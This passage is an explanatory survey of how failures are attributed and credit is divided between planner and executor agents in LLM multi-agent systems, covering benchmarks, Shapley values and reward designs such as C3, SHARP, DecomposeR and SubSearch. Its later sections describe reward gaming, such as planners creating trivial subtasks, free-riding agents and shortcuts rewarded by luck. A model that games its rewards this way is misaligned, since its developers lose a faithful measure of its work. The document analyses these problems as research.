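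Both tests leave more to judgement than the formulas suggest. Zhang and colleagues' definition has the later actions "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Taken literally, this means that correcting the first mistake would also remove every later one, so the first mistake would always be decisive, even if it was harmless. Under the inevitability formula, by contrast, failure would rarely be inevitable before the last step, because a language model might always recover by luck, for example if the aggregator happened to produce A's birth year from its training data. The rule about roles prevents this only if the annotators agree on each agent's job.

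### How accurately can a language model find the cause?

Zhang and colleagues' data set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. An algorithm generated 126 of the systems, and each of these contributed one run. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system in which an orchestrator directs agents that do tasks such as browsing the web and reading files. Three experts spent about 84 hours naming one responsible agent and one decisive step for each run. They were unsure of 15–30% of their initial labels and settled those by discussion.

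The researchers then tested three ways of having GPT-4o do the same job:

- **All at once:** The model reads the whole record and names the agent and the step.
- **Step by step:** The model reads one more step at a time and stops when it sees a mistake.
- **Binary search:** The model decides which half of the record contains the mistake, then repeats this with that half until one step is left.

The table gives their accuracy when the model also knew the right answer to the task.

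| Method | Agent, generated systems | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, generated systems | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All at once | 54.3% | 55.2% | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 34.5% | 25.5% | 7.0% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 51.7% | 24.0% | 6.9% |

Reading everything at once worked best for finding the agent, but it was worse than guessing at finding the step in the generated systems. When the three methods were not given the right answer, all of them were worse than guessing at finding the step in these systems, scoring 13.5–16.6%.

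The methods did better at identifying patterns across runs. All three correctly identified Magentic-One's web-browsing agent as the most frequent cause of failure. A developer could therefore use such a method to decide which agent to improve first, even though it is unreliable on any single run.

Failures in Who&When are hard to attribute partly because it records what each agent wrote but not everything the agent received. A reader who sees the birth year 1930 cannot tell whether the executor misread a clear request or received an unclear one. Chen and colleagues judged that this makes at least 21% of the cases impossible to attribute reliably.

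TraceElephant therefore also records the inputs. It contains 220 failed runs from Magentic-One, the team-building system CaptainAgent, and SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single programming agent, but its planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. A GPT-4o agent that could look up individual steps correctly identified the component at fault in 65.9% of runs and the step at fault in 30.3%. Without the inputs and the system description, its accuracy fell to 54% and 17%.

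Chen and colleagues also tried rerunning the system from up to three suspected steps, changing the instruction at each. This raised step accuracy to 33.3%. The rerun was only a partial test of correction, because they checked whether the next three steps improved, not whether the whole run succeeded. They limited the check this way because many failures came from the system's overall design, and correcting one step might not have saved the run.

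More recent methods are better but still miss the responsible step in half or more of the Who&When runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that traces how information passed between steps, picks up to four suspects and asks a model which repair would have made the run succeed. Without access to the correct answers, the method finds the responsible step in 50.0% of the generated-system runs and 32.8% of the Magentic-One runs. It finds the responsible agent in 66.7% and 74.1%, respectively. The previous best step accuracies were 45.6% and 29.3%, so the improvement on Magentic-One is about two of 58 runs.

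A model trained specifically for this task scored higher, but on a different test. *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reports that its model identified the agent at fault 81.0% of the time and the step 63.3%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with no special training, reached 54.3% and 32.7%. These results are not comparable with those on Who&When, because the labels came from an automated process that replayed runs and planted faults. The location of a planted fault is known, but planted faults may be easier to recognise than natural ones.

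### Why the planner's share of the blame is uncertain

The planner usually acts first, so a rule that picks the earliest decisive error tends to assign the failure to the planner when any one of several corrections would have saved the run. Suppose the executor made a serious mistake in each of 100 failed runs. In 40 of them, the planner's request was also slightly unclear, and correcting either agent would have saved the run. The earliest-error rule assigns 40 failures to the planner and 60 to the executor. A latest-error rule would assign all 100 to the executor.

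A planner can also be blamed for not preventing other agents' mistakes. It could almost always have asked for a second source or added a check. Whether omitting these was a mistake depends on how much the annotator expects of a plan.

Experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts independently marked every step they thought had contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, only one expert marked 56.1%, two marked 27.8%, and all three marked 16.2%. In one example, whether a step counted as a mistake depended on whether the annotator expected the agents to search the web first or would also accept starting with code.

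These percentages probably overstate the disagreement about the main cause, because the experts could mark any number of steps, and a minor fault marked by only one expert counts as a disagreement. When TraceElephant's annotators each had to choose one step, their agreement before discussion was 0.64 for the step and 0.72 for the responsible component on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A benchmark that accepts only one answer will therefore sometimes mark a reasonable alternative wrong. In and colleagues argue that this flaw in benchmark design, rather than a lack of model ability, is the main reason for the low scores on Who&When. They propose ranking steps by how many experts marked them.

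Other errors favour the planner. If an executor guesses at an unclear subtask, the wrong result appears in the executor's step. With the ambiguous instructions in *OrchestraBench*, for example, a record of outputs alone would show only a model getting its arithmetic wrong. Liao and colleagues give their model rules requiring it to distinguish the author of a plan from the agent that carries it out, and an unclear instruction from a failure to follow a clear one. They do not test how much these rules help.

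Automated judges may also miss planning mistakes because these mistakes happen early. In TraceElephant's Magentic-One runs, step accuracy was 8% when the decisive error fell in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. An early mistake in splitting a task may have no visible effect until much later, when another agent's step fails. The earliest-error rule can therefore overstate the planner's responsibility in the human labels while the automated judge understates it, and the two errors may not cancel out.

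### How human annotators classify unclear cases

An annotator can also describe what went wrong without choosing a single culprit. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a taxonomy for this purpose called MAST, which has 14 failure modes in three groups: specification and system design, misalignment between agents, and verification or termination of the task. According to the conference version, the researchers built MAST from 150 runs and collected labels for more than 1,600 runs from seven systems.

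None of the 14 modes is "faulty decomposition", so annotators have to record such faults by their effects. In the invented run, the executor guessed which Director A the planner meant. This fits "fail to ask for clarification", which *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) describes as going ahead despite ambiguity. That mode makes up 6.8% of the failures in MAST's data. The label describes the executor's behaviour, although the planner wrote the unclear request. The verifier's approval would count as "incorrect verification" (9.1%). If the planner had identified A clearly and the executor had ignored this, the label would be "disobey task specification" (11.8%).

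That last mode belongs to the specification and system design group, so the group's total includes cases where executors ignored good instructions, not only planning mistakes.

Newer taxonomies pay more attention to handoffs between agents. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes AgentAsk, a scheme with four types of handoff failure: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. The confusion between two people with the same name would probably count as a data gap or referential drift. Either label places the fault in the message between planner and executor, where a developer would repair it.

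*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) groups discovery and delegation failures separately. One mode in that group is "scope distortion", and the nearest MAST mode is "disobey task specification". A problem classified as a delegation failure in the first taxonomy can therefore look like disobedience in MAST.

### Does any benchmark label decomposition faults separately?

*Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) comes closest to separating planning failures from execution failures. A judge model compares each plan with a reference and marks any of six types of planning error, such as misunderstanding the goal or ending the plan too early. The benchmark measures execution success separately. A low planning score indicates a problem in the plan, such as a missing constraint or an unsuitable tool, while a high planning score with low execution success suggests that the executor is at fault.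 But comparing the two scores does not identify the cause of each failed run, and the judge may mark down a good plan that differs from the reference.

The attribution benchmarks instead label the agent responsible for each failure. In TraceElephant, planners and orchestrators were responsible for 18–29% of failures, depending on the system. Agents that act on the outside world, for example by browsing the web or editing code, caused about half. The planners' and orchestrators' share includes wrong choices of agent and poor coordination as well as faulty task decomposition, so if the labels are right, decomposition alone accounts for a smaller share.

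The least-to-most prompting and DecompRC papers separate the two kinds of fault by sorting failures by hand. But their samples are small and come from question answering, so they provide little evidence of how often planners cause failures in agents that book travel or edit code.

A developer can separate the faults in a single run more directly when the true sub-answers are available. In the invented run, the aggregator would name A if given all four correct years, so neither the choice of subquestions nor the aggregator is at fault. The developer can then send the same four requests to several capable executors, without the original question. If most of them also return the namesake's birth year, the planner should reword its request, but if only the original executor does, that executor needs repair.

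## How is credit divided between planner and executor in training?

The simplest way to train a planner and an executor by reinforcement learning is to give both the same reward, based on the final answer.

### One reward for the whole run

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training method, the system attempts each question several times. As Zhang explains, the learning signal for run *i*, called its advantage, is its reward *R*<sub>i</sub> minus the average reward of all *G* attempts:

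*A*<sub>i</sub> = *R*<sub>i</sub> − (*R*<sub>1</sub> + … + *R*<sub>G</sub>) / *G*.

Training makes everything the agents wrote in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive, and less likely if it is negative.

Suppose the system tries four times to determine which of two directors lived longer. Director A lived from 1900 to 1980 and Director B from 1910 to 1970, so asking only for the death years happens to give the right answer.

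| Run | Plan | Execution | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All four years | Correct | 1 | +0.25 |
| 2 | All four years | One birth year wrong | 0 | −0.75 |
| 3 | Death years only | Correct | 1 | +0.25 |
| 4 | Death years only | Correct | 1 | +0.25 |

The advantages of the sound plan add up to −0.50 and those of the faulty plan to +0.50, so this update trains the planner to leave out the birth years.

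Over many questions, the planner learns from the gap between the success rates of sound and faulty plans. In the earlier invented example, a stronger executor narrows this gap from 40 percentage points to 15, and detecting the smaller gap with the same confidence takes nearly four times as many runs. An executor that learns to succeed with faulty plans therefore slows the planner's training. If faulty plans succeed as often as sound ones on the training questions, a shared reward does not train the planner to prefer sound plans.

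Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) note in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that shared rewards can also encourage free-riding, because an agent that contributes little still receives the team's reward. In long runs, a single score has to cover many decisions. Zhang cites an experiment in which agents trained this way ended up repeating the same safe actions.

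### How much did each agent contribute?

The next table gives invented success rates for a weak and a strong version of each agent.

| | Weak executor | Strong executor |
|---|---|---|
| **Weak planner** | 30% | 35% |
| **Strong planner** | 50% | 75% |

Upgrading both agents raises the success rate by 45 points. One way to divide the gain is to start with the strong pair and replace one agent at a time with its weak version. Replacing the planner lowers the success rate from 75% to 35%, which credits the planner with 40 points. Replacing the executor lowers it to 50%, which credits the executor with 25. The credits total 65 points, 20 more than the gain.

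Upgrading one agent at a time from the weak pair has the opposite problem. The planner gets 20 points and the executor 5, for a total of 25, which leaves out the 20 points that appear only when both agents are strong. Downgrading from the strong pair counts those 20 points twice.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the agents could join the team:

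- Planner: (20 + 40) / 2 = 30 points
- Executor: (5 + 25) / 2 = 15 points.

These add up to exactly 45. The rule splits the 20 joint points equally by convention, so the equal shares don't show how much each agent contributed to them. The result also depends on which weak agents the engineer picks for comparison.

One-at-a-time replacement can also give too little credit. Suppose either strong agent could reach 70% with a weak partner, for instance because the strong executor repairs bad plans. Downgrading either agent in the strong pair would then lower the score by only 5 points, so the two credits would total 10 of the 45 points gained. The Shapley values would be 22.5 points each. An engineer who relied on replacement alone might conclude that neither agent matters much.

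With two agents, Shapley values require four success rates, one for each combination of agents. Each additional agent doubles the number of combinations, so ten agents need 1,024 success rates, and exact values for a team of 100 are infeasible to compute.

### Replacing one message

A training method does not have to divide up the total. It can instead ask whether one plan was better than others the planner might have written. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, do this with a method called C3:

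1. Record everything the agents read and write during a run.
2. Return to the point where an agent wrote a message, such as a plan, and have it write several alternatives.
3. Continue the run from each alternative several times and average the rewards.
4. Subtract the average reward of the other alternatives. The difference is the message's advantage.

Suppose Director B lived from 1920 to 1990, so the death years point to the wrong person. The planner writes four plans, and the system runs each one four times. The plan with all four years succeeds in 75% of its runs, a plan asking for ages at death in 100%, the death-year plan in 25%, and a plan that omits one birth year in 50%. The advantage of the four-year plan is

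0.75 − (1.00 + 0.25 + 0.50) / 3 = 0.17,

and that of the death-year plan is 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50. One failed lookup no longer makes the four-year plan look worse than the faulty one.

The estimates are still noisy. With *n* alternatives and *B* runs in total, the variance of the noise is σ²*n*² / (*B*(*n* − 1)), where σ² is the variance of the reward for a given message. For four alternatives and 16 runs, this is σ²/3. If about half the runs succeed, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.29, which is larger than the four-year plan's advantage of 0.17.

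Chen and colleagues tested C3 on two agents, one that writes a plan and one that writes the solution. Using four continuations per message, C3's rankings correlated at 0.69 with a reference based on 16 continuations. Two such references correlated at 0.73 with each other, so there was little room to do better. A model trained on the same runs to predict each message's value reached only 0.29. A two-agent team trained with C3 scored 8.28 points higher on the mathematics set MATH500 than the stronger of two existing methods.

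The noise formula does not depend on the number of agents, but a fixed budget of runs has to cover every decision. Eight runs spread over five decisions leave fewer than two alternatives per decision, too few to compare. The method also requires each rerun to start from the same situation, and restoring the text does not undo a payment an agent has already sent or an edit it has made to a database outside the system.

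C3 reduces wrongful blame of the planner by averaging over the executor's mistakes, but it can still reward shortcuts that reach the right answer by luck. If Director B lived from 1910 to 1970, the death-year plan could succeed in every continuation and receive full credit, because C3 measures a plan's effect on the answer to that question. The training set must therefore include enough questions on which the shortcut fails.

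### Removing one agent

Other methods delete an agent's contribution instead of replacing it. Chen and colleagues argue that deletion measures something different, because later agents then receive inputs they would not normally see. For example, a solver that usually gets a plan may do unusually badly without one. The resulting error is the same for every message the agent might have written, so it does not change how those messages rank. But the error can differ between agents, which matters when dividing credit between planner and executor. More runs do not reduce it.

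Li and colleagues removed one agent at a time from a team in which one agent thinks and the other solves. This often improved results on math problems, but the gains varied across models and datasets.

*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) applies removal to a planner with several workers, in a method called SHARP. A worker's credit is

credit = *R*(full run) − *R*(run without that worker),

where *R* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. SHARP describes this as an approximation of the Shapley value, but it considers only the case where the worker joins last. In the two-by-two example, replacement from the strong pair did the same thing and produced credits of 40 and 25 instead of 30 and 15.

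The planner's credit comes from its workers. SHARP sets negative worker credits to zero, averages them all and multiplies the result by a constant λ. It never tests a different plan. Suppose that removing any lookup leaves the system unable to answer:

| Run | Average worker credit | Planner's credit |
|---|---|---|
| All four years, right answer | 1 | λ |
| All four years, one lookup wrong, wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
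| Death years only, right answer | 1 | λ |

The planner receives as much credit for a lucky shortcut as for a sound plan, and none for a sound plan that an executor spoils. In SHARP, every agent also receives a shared reward for the final answer and a reward for valid tool calls, but neither would distinguish the first row from the third.

SHARP averaged 32.6% across four sets of search questions. MATPO, which gives all agents the same reward, was the next best method at 30.8%, and a single agent trained with GRPO averaged 27.9%. The gain over MATPO is small, and the reward for tool calls may account for some of it.

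### Training the planner with a frozen executor

Freezing an agent means leaving its weights unchanged while another agent learns. For its Agent Swarm system, *Kimi K2.5* trains the orchestrator and freezes the subagents, which are earlier versions of the model. Training treats the subagents' replies like results from a search engine. The report justifies this design by the difficulty of dividing credit and the instability of training all the agents together.

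The orchestrator's reward is

*r* = λ<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>parallel</sub> + λ<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>finish</sub> + *r*<sub>perf</sub>.

- ***r*<sub>parallel</sub>** rewards launching subagents. Without it, the orchestrator can settle into using only one agent.
- ***r*<sub>finish</sub>** rewards the share of subtasks that the subagents complete.
- ***r*<sub>perf</sub>** rewards the quality of the final result.

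The weights λ<sub>1</sub> and λ<sub>2</sub> shrink to zero during training, so the orchestrator eventually learns from the final result alone. None of the three terms measures whether the subtasks settle the original question. The death-year plan can score on all three because it launches two subagents, both can finish, and the answer is sometimes right.

The system also limits "critical steps", which measure how long a run takes when subagents work at the same time. The count for each stage is the orchestrator's steps plus those of the slowest subagent. If the orchestrator takes one step to launch four subagents that need 3, 3, 3 and 12 steps, the stage has 13 critical steps. Splitting the longest job into two parallel jobs of six steps reduces this to seven, but adding more three-step jobs does not change the count.

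Compared with a single agent, Agent Swarm raised the F1 score on broad search tasks from 72.8% to 79.0% and cut waiting time by a factor of up to 4.5. These results do not show how freezing the subagents compares with training them alongside the orchestrator.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* groups Puppeteer, an academic system, with Agent Swarm. In both, one orchestrator sends tasks to a pool of subagents and combines their results. The survey counts Puppeteer as direct research on rewards and orchestration but only as indirect evidence on credit assignment.

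Freezing the executor keeps each plan's average success rate fixed during training and prevents the executor from learning to compensate for bad plans. Individual runs are still noisy, though. If a sound plan needs four lookups and each is correct 95% of the time, executor errors make the plan fail in 19% of runs, and each failure makes the planner less likely to produce that plan again. Running every plan several times, as C3 does, reduces this noise but takes more compute.

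The planner can also become too closely fitted to one executor, as with Zenkner and colleagues' solver-aware planner. In the earlier invented example, a planner trained with the database executor would learn to ask for four years, and would keep asking for them after a switch to the obituary executor, which is much better at finding ages. *Kimi K2.5* changes executors during training, starting with small subagents to save computation and moving to larger ones later. The orchestrator might therefore first learn to make subtasks very simple and then have to unlearn this.

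### Rewarding the split separately

A separate reward can keep executor mistakes out of the planner's score, but only if it measures something important about the plan. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ParallelSearch*, train a model to split questions whose parts it can look up at the same time. They use the question types in HotpotQA, where comparison questions count as splittable and bridging questions, whose lookups depend on each other, do not. The decomposition reward is

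- λ<sub>d</sub> for leaving an unsplittable question whole
- αλ<sub>d</sub>, with α greater than 1, for splitting a splittable question
- 0 otherwise.

The larger reward compensates for the smaller number of splittable questions in the training data. The formula depends on whether the model split the question, not on the content of the subquestions. Two irrelevant searches would therefore earn the same full αλ<sub>d</sub> as the death-year plan.

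The benefit of this term is uncertain. Without it, the model still split 90.9% of HotpotQA's splittable questions and answered 63.6% correctly. With λ<sub>d</sub> at 0.15, the figures were 94.3% and 65.6%. Raising the weight to 0.35 lowered accuracy to 62.0%. Zhao and colleagues also compared their trained model with an older search agent that was encouraged to split questions only by its prompt. The trained model was more accurate in five of six comparisons. In the sixth, it split 60.9% of questions and answered 57.3% correctly, while the older agent split 19.7% and answered 59.8% correctly.

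*DecomposeR* (Hussain, Wu and Lu, 2026) assesses the plan itself in a system that writes research reports. A planner draws up a graph of searches and short summaries that lead to a final answer, and revises it after seeing the search results. An answerer writes the summaries and the report. Both use the same 8-billion-parameter model with separate add-on weights, and training has two stages.

In the planner stage, an invalid graph earns nothing. A valid one earns

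0.40 × coverage + 0.30 × search quality + 0.30 × graph structure.

Coverage measures how closely the plan's text matches a list of points that a good report should include. Search quality measures the same match for the search queries and also rewards queries that differ from each other. Graph structure rewards plans that have several branches and use evidence in more than one of them. The reward does not depend on the answerer's output, so the answerer's mistakes cannot count against the planner.

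In the second stage, the planner stays fixed and the answerer learns. Half of the answerer's reward depends on whether each summary covers the points the planner listed for it, so the answerer can earn this half even by following a bad plan. The other half depends on the quality of the final report and on how much of the summaries' content the report uses. When Hussain and colleagues removed the reward for using the summaries, the overlap between the summaries and the final report fell from 0.82 to 0.61, but quality scores fell by only about one point. A bad plan can therefore escape notice, because the answerer can bypass it with little effect on the result.

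The next table compares versions of the system on three sets of research tasks.

| Training | DeepResearchBench | HealthBench | ResearchQA-Mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 36.3 | 39.1 | 63.8 |
| Both agents together, one final-answer reward | 37.1 | 38.3 | 66.9 |
| Two stages, separate rewards | 41.8 | 42.0 | 71.4 |
| Two stages, without coverage | 36.3 | 37.9 | 65.2 |
| Two stages, without search quality | 38.9 | 39.7 | 68.8 |
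| Two stages, without graph structure | 34.1 | 35.8 | 66.3 |

Training in two stages with separate rewards scored 3.7 to 4.7 points higher than training with the shared reward. The two-stage version also received much more detailed feedback, so the comparison does not show how much the staging helped. Without either the coverage or the graph-structure reward, two-stage training did worse than training with the shared reward on all three sets.

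A swap experiment suggests that the planner itself improved. Hussain and colleagues gave plans from different planners to GPT-4.1, which was not involved in the training. On DeepResearchBench, its reports scored 39.8 with plans from the two-stage planner, 37.5 with those from the jointly trained planner and 35.4 with those from the planner that had no reinforcement learning. The order was the same on the other two sets, so the two-stage planner's advantage did not depend on the answerer from its own system.

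### When a right answer cancels the decomposition reward

Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke (2026), in *SubSearch*, combine rewards for splitting and answering in a way that treats right and wrong answers differently. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the formula is

*r* = *R*<sub>answer</sub> + β(1 − *R*<sub>answer</sub>) × ½(*answerability* + *decomposition*).

*R*<sub>answer</sub> is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answerability measures how similar each subquestion is to the documents the search returns. The decomposition score is higher when the subquestions together resemble the original question, and when each is relevant but different from the others.

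When the answer is right, 1 − *R*<sub>answer</sub> is zero, so neither score affects the reward. The table shows the effect, assuming β is 0.5 and the two scores average 0.8 for a sound split and 0.6 for a faulty one. A plain weighted sum adds both scores whether or not the answer is right.

| Invented figures | Plain weighted sum | SubSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Sound split, right answer | 1.40 | 1.00 |
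| Faulty split, right answer | 1.30 | 1.00 |
| Sound split, wrong answer | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Faulty split, wrong answer | 0.30 | 0.30 |

SubSearch gives a sound decomposition a reward of 0.40 instead of 0 when the final answer is wrong, which reduces the unfair penalty. But when the final answer is right, a faulty decomposition receives the full 1.00, the same as a sound one, so SubSearch cannot correct bad decompositions that are hidden by a right answer.

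Petcu and colleagues tried the plain sum and rejected it because it penalised runs with imperfect subquestions even when the answer was right. Their choice is reasonable if the decomposition score is unreliable, because an unusual but valid split should not lose reward. Their score measures similarity of meaning, so it might not detect missing birth years. But even with a score that could detect such faults, the formula would ignore them in every run that ended in a right answer.

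The weight β also changes during training. It is higher when most recent answers were wrong and falls as accuracy improves, so the decomposition score's influence fades, as does that of the extra terms in Kimi K2.5's reward.

With a 3-billion-parameter model, SubSearch answered 36.2% of HotpotQA questions correctly. The same model, given the same instructions to split questions but no reward for the quality of the subquestions, answered 30.2% correctly. On MuSiQue, another set of questions that require several facts, accuracy rose only from 9.9% to 10.1%. These scores measure only final answers, so they do not show whether the model got better at splitting questions.

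### Needless subtasks and other ways to game the reward

Any reward for splitting encourages the planner to split a task more than necessary. Kimi K2.5's reward for completed subtasks discourages the orchestrator from launching subagents that achieve nothing, but the orchestrator can still earn it by creating trivial subtasks. The limit on critical steps removes most of the benefit of adding such subtasks, and the incentive eventually disappears as the reward weights shrink.

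Zhao and colleagues subtract reward when the model takes more than one round of searching on a splittable question. The penalty counts rounds, and a single round can contain many subquestions, so packing ten unnecessary subquestions into one round would cost nothing. SubSearch's prompt sets a limit of three per search. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Dep-Search*, use a penalty that starts only above a threshold. If a run makes *N* calls to split a question and the threshold is *k*, the penalty is

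λ(*N* − *k*) when *N* is greater than *k*, and 0 otherwise.

With a threshold of four and λ at 0.1, for example, six calls would incur a penalty of 0.2. Splitting a question into four or fewer calls incurs no penalty, but six calls incur the same penalty whether the question needs all six or only two.

Zhao and colleagues report that a rival method that penalises long runs may teach the agent not to search even when it lacks the facts. Their own formula also penalises a model that answers without searching.

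In DecomposeR, extra searches have diminishing value. The score for *k* searches is 1 − 1/*k*, which rises from 0.50 for two searches to 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. After weighting, going from four searches to eight adds less than 0.01 to the planner's reward. Duplicates also lower the part of the reward given for distinct queries. If a plan has two queries with a similarity of 0.2 and the planner adds an exact copy of one, the extra search adds 0.01 to the reward, but the average similarity between queries rises from 0.2 to 0.47, which subtracts 0.04.

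Rewarding differences in wording could lower the reward for a sound plan that needs four very similar lookups, such as "When was Director A born?" and "When was Director B born?" Similarity measures can also give too much credit to text that is on topic but incomplete, as Hussain and colleagues acknowledge. A learned score such as Agent-Oriented Planning's reward model could replace similarity measures, but a planner trained on it might learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

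SHARP discourages duplicates in another way. If two workers look up the same date, removing either worker changes nothing, so both get zero credit and the planner's average falls. A deliberate second check on an important fact loses credit for the same reason.

### Kinds of credit that remain little studied

Two surveys from 2026, neither of which claims to cover the whole field, show where research is thin. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* classifies 84 works by the smallest unit that receives a reward or credit. That unit is the agent in 23 works, the role in ten, the orchestrator in eight and a single turn in five. Only two works assign reward or credit to individual messages, and C3 is the only one that estimates what would have happened with a different message. The survey found no reinforcement learning method that explicitly trains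 a system to decide when to stop.

Zhang covers 56 methods for assigning credit in language-model training, four of them designed mainly for several agents. Open questions include how to credit an agent for sending a useful message and how to handle teams of dozens of agents, since removing agents one at a time requires a separate evaluation for each. Zhang describes C3 as using a language model to guess how a changed run would have ended, but the current version of C3 continues the run and observes the result.

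The first survey also argues that ordinary training runs cannot show whether creating an agent was a good decision. Suppose an orchestrator adds a fact-checker only when a question looks hard. The system gets 50% of the hard questions right with the checker and 80% of the easy ones without it. The checker may still have helped, because the success rate on the hard questions might have been only 35% without it. The training records do not include that rate because the orchestrator never tried the hard questions without the checker. Estimating the checker's effect requires runs that start from the same point with and without it, or strong assumptions about the missing runs.

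Zhang makes a related point about hidden information. If an orchestrator creates a checker in half its runs, for reasons the records omit, and every run succeeds, it is impossible to tell from the records even whether creating a checker helps or harms on average. Each run with a checker may have needed it to succeed, while the other runs did not need one. Alternatively, the checker may never have helped, and would have made the other runs fail.

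Reruns like C3's can settle how to divide credit when the system can return to the same state and try both options. This is practical for a short text exchange between two agents. It is much harder for an orchestrator directing hundreds of subagents on live websites, where each comparison may require repeating thousands of steps and the sites may have changed between runs.
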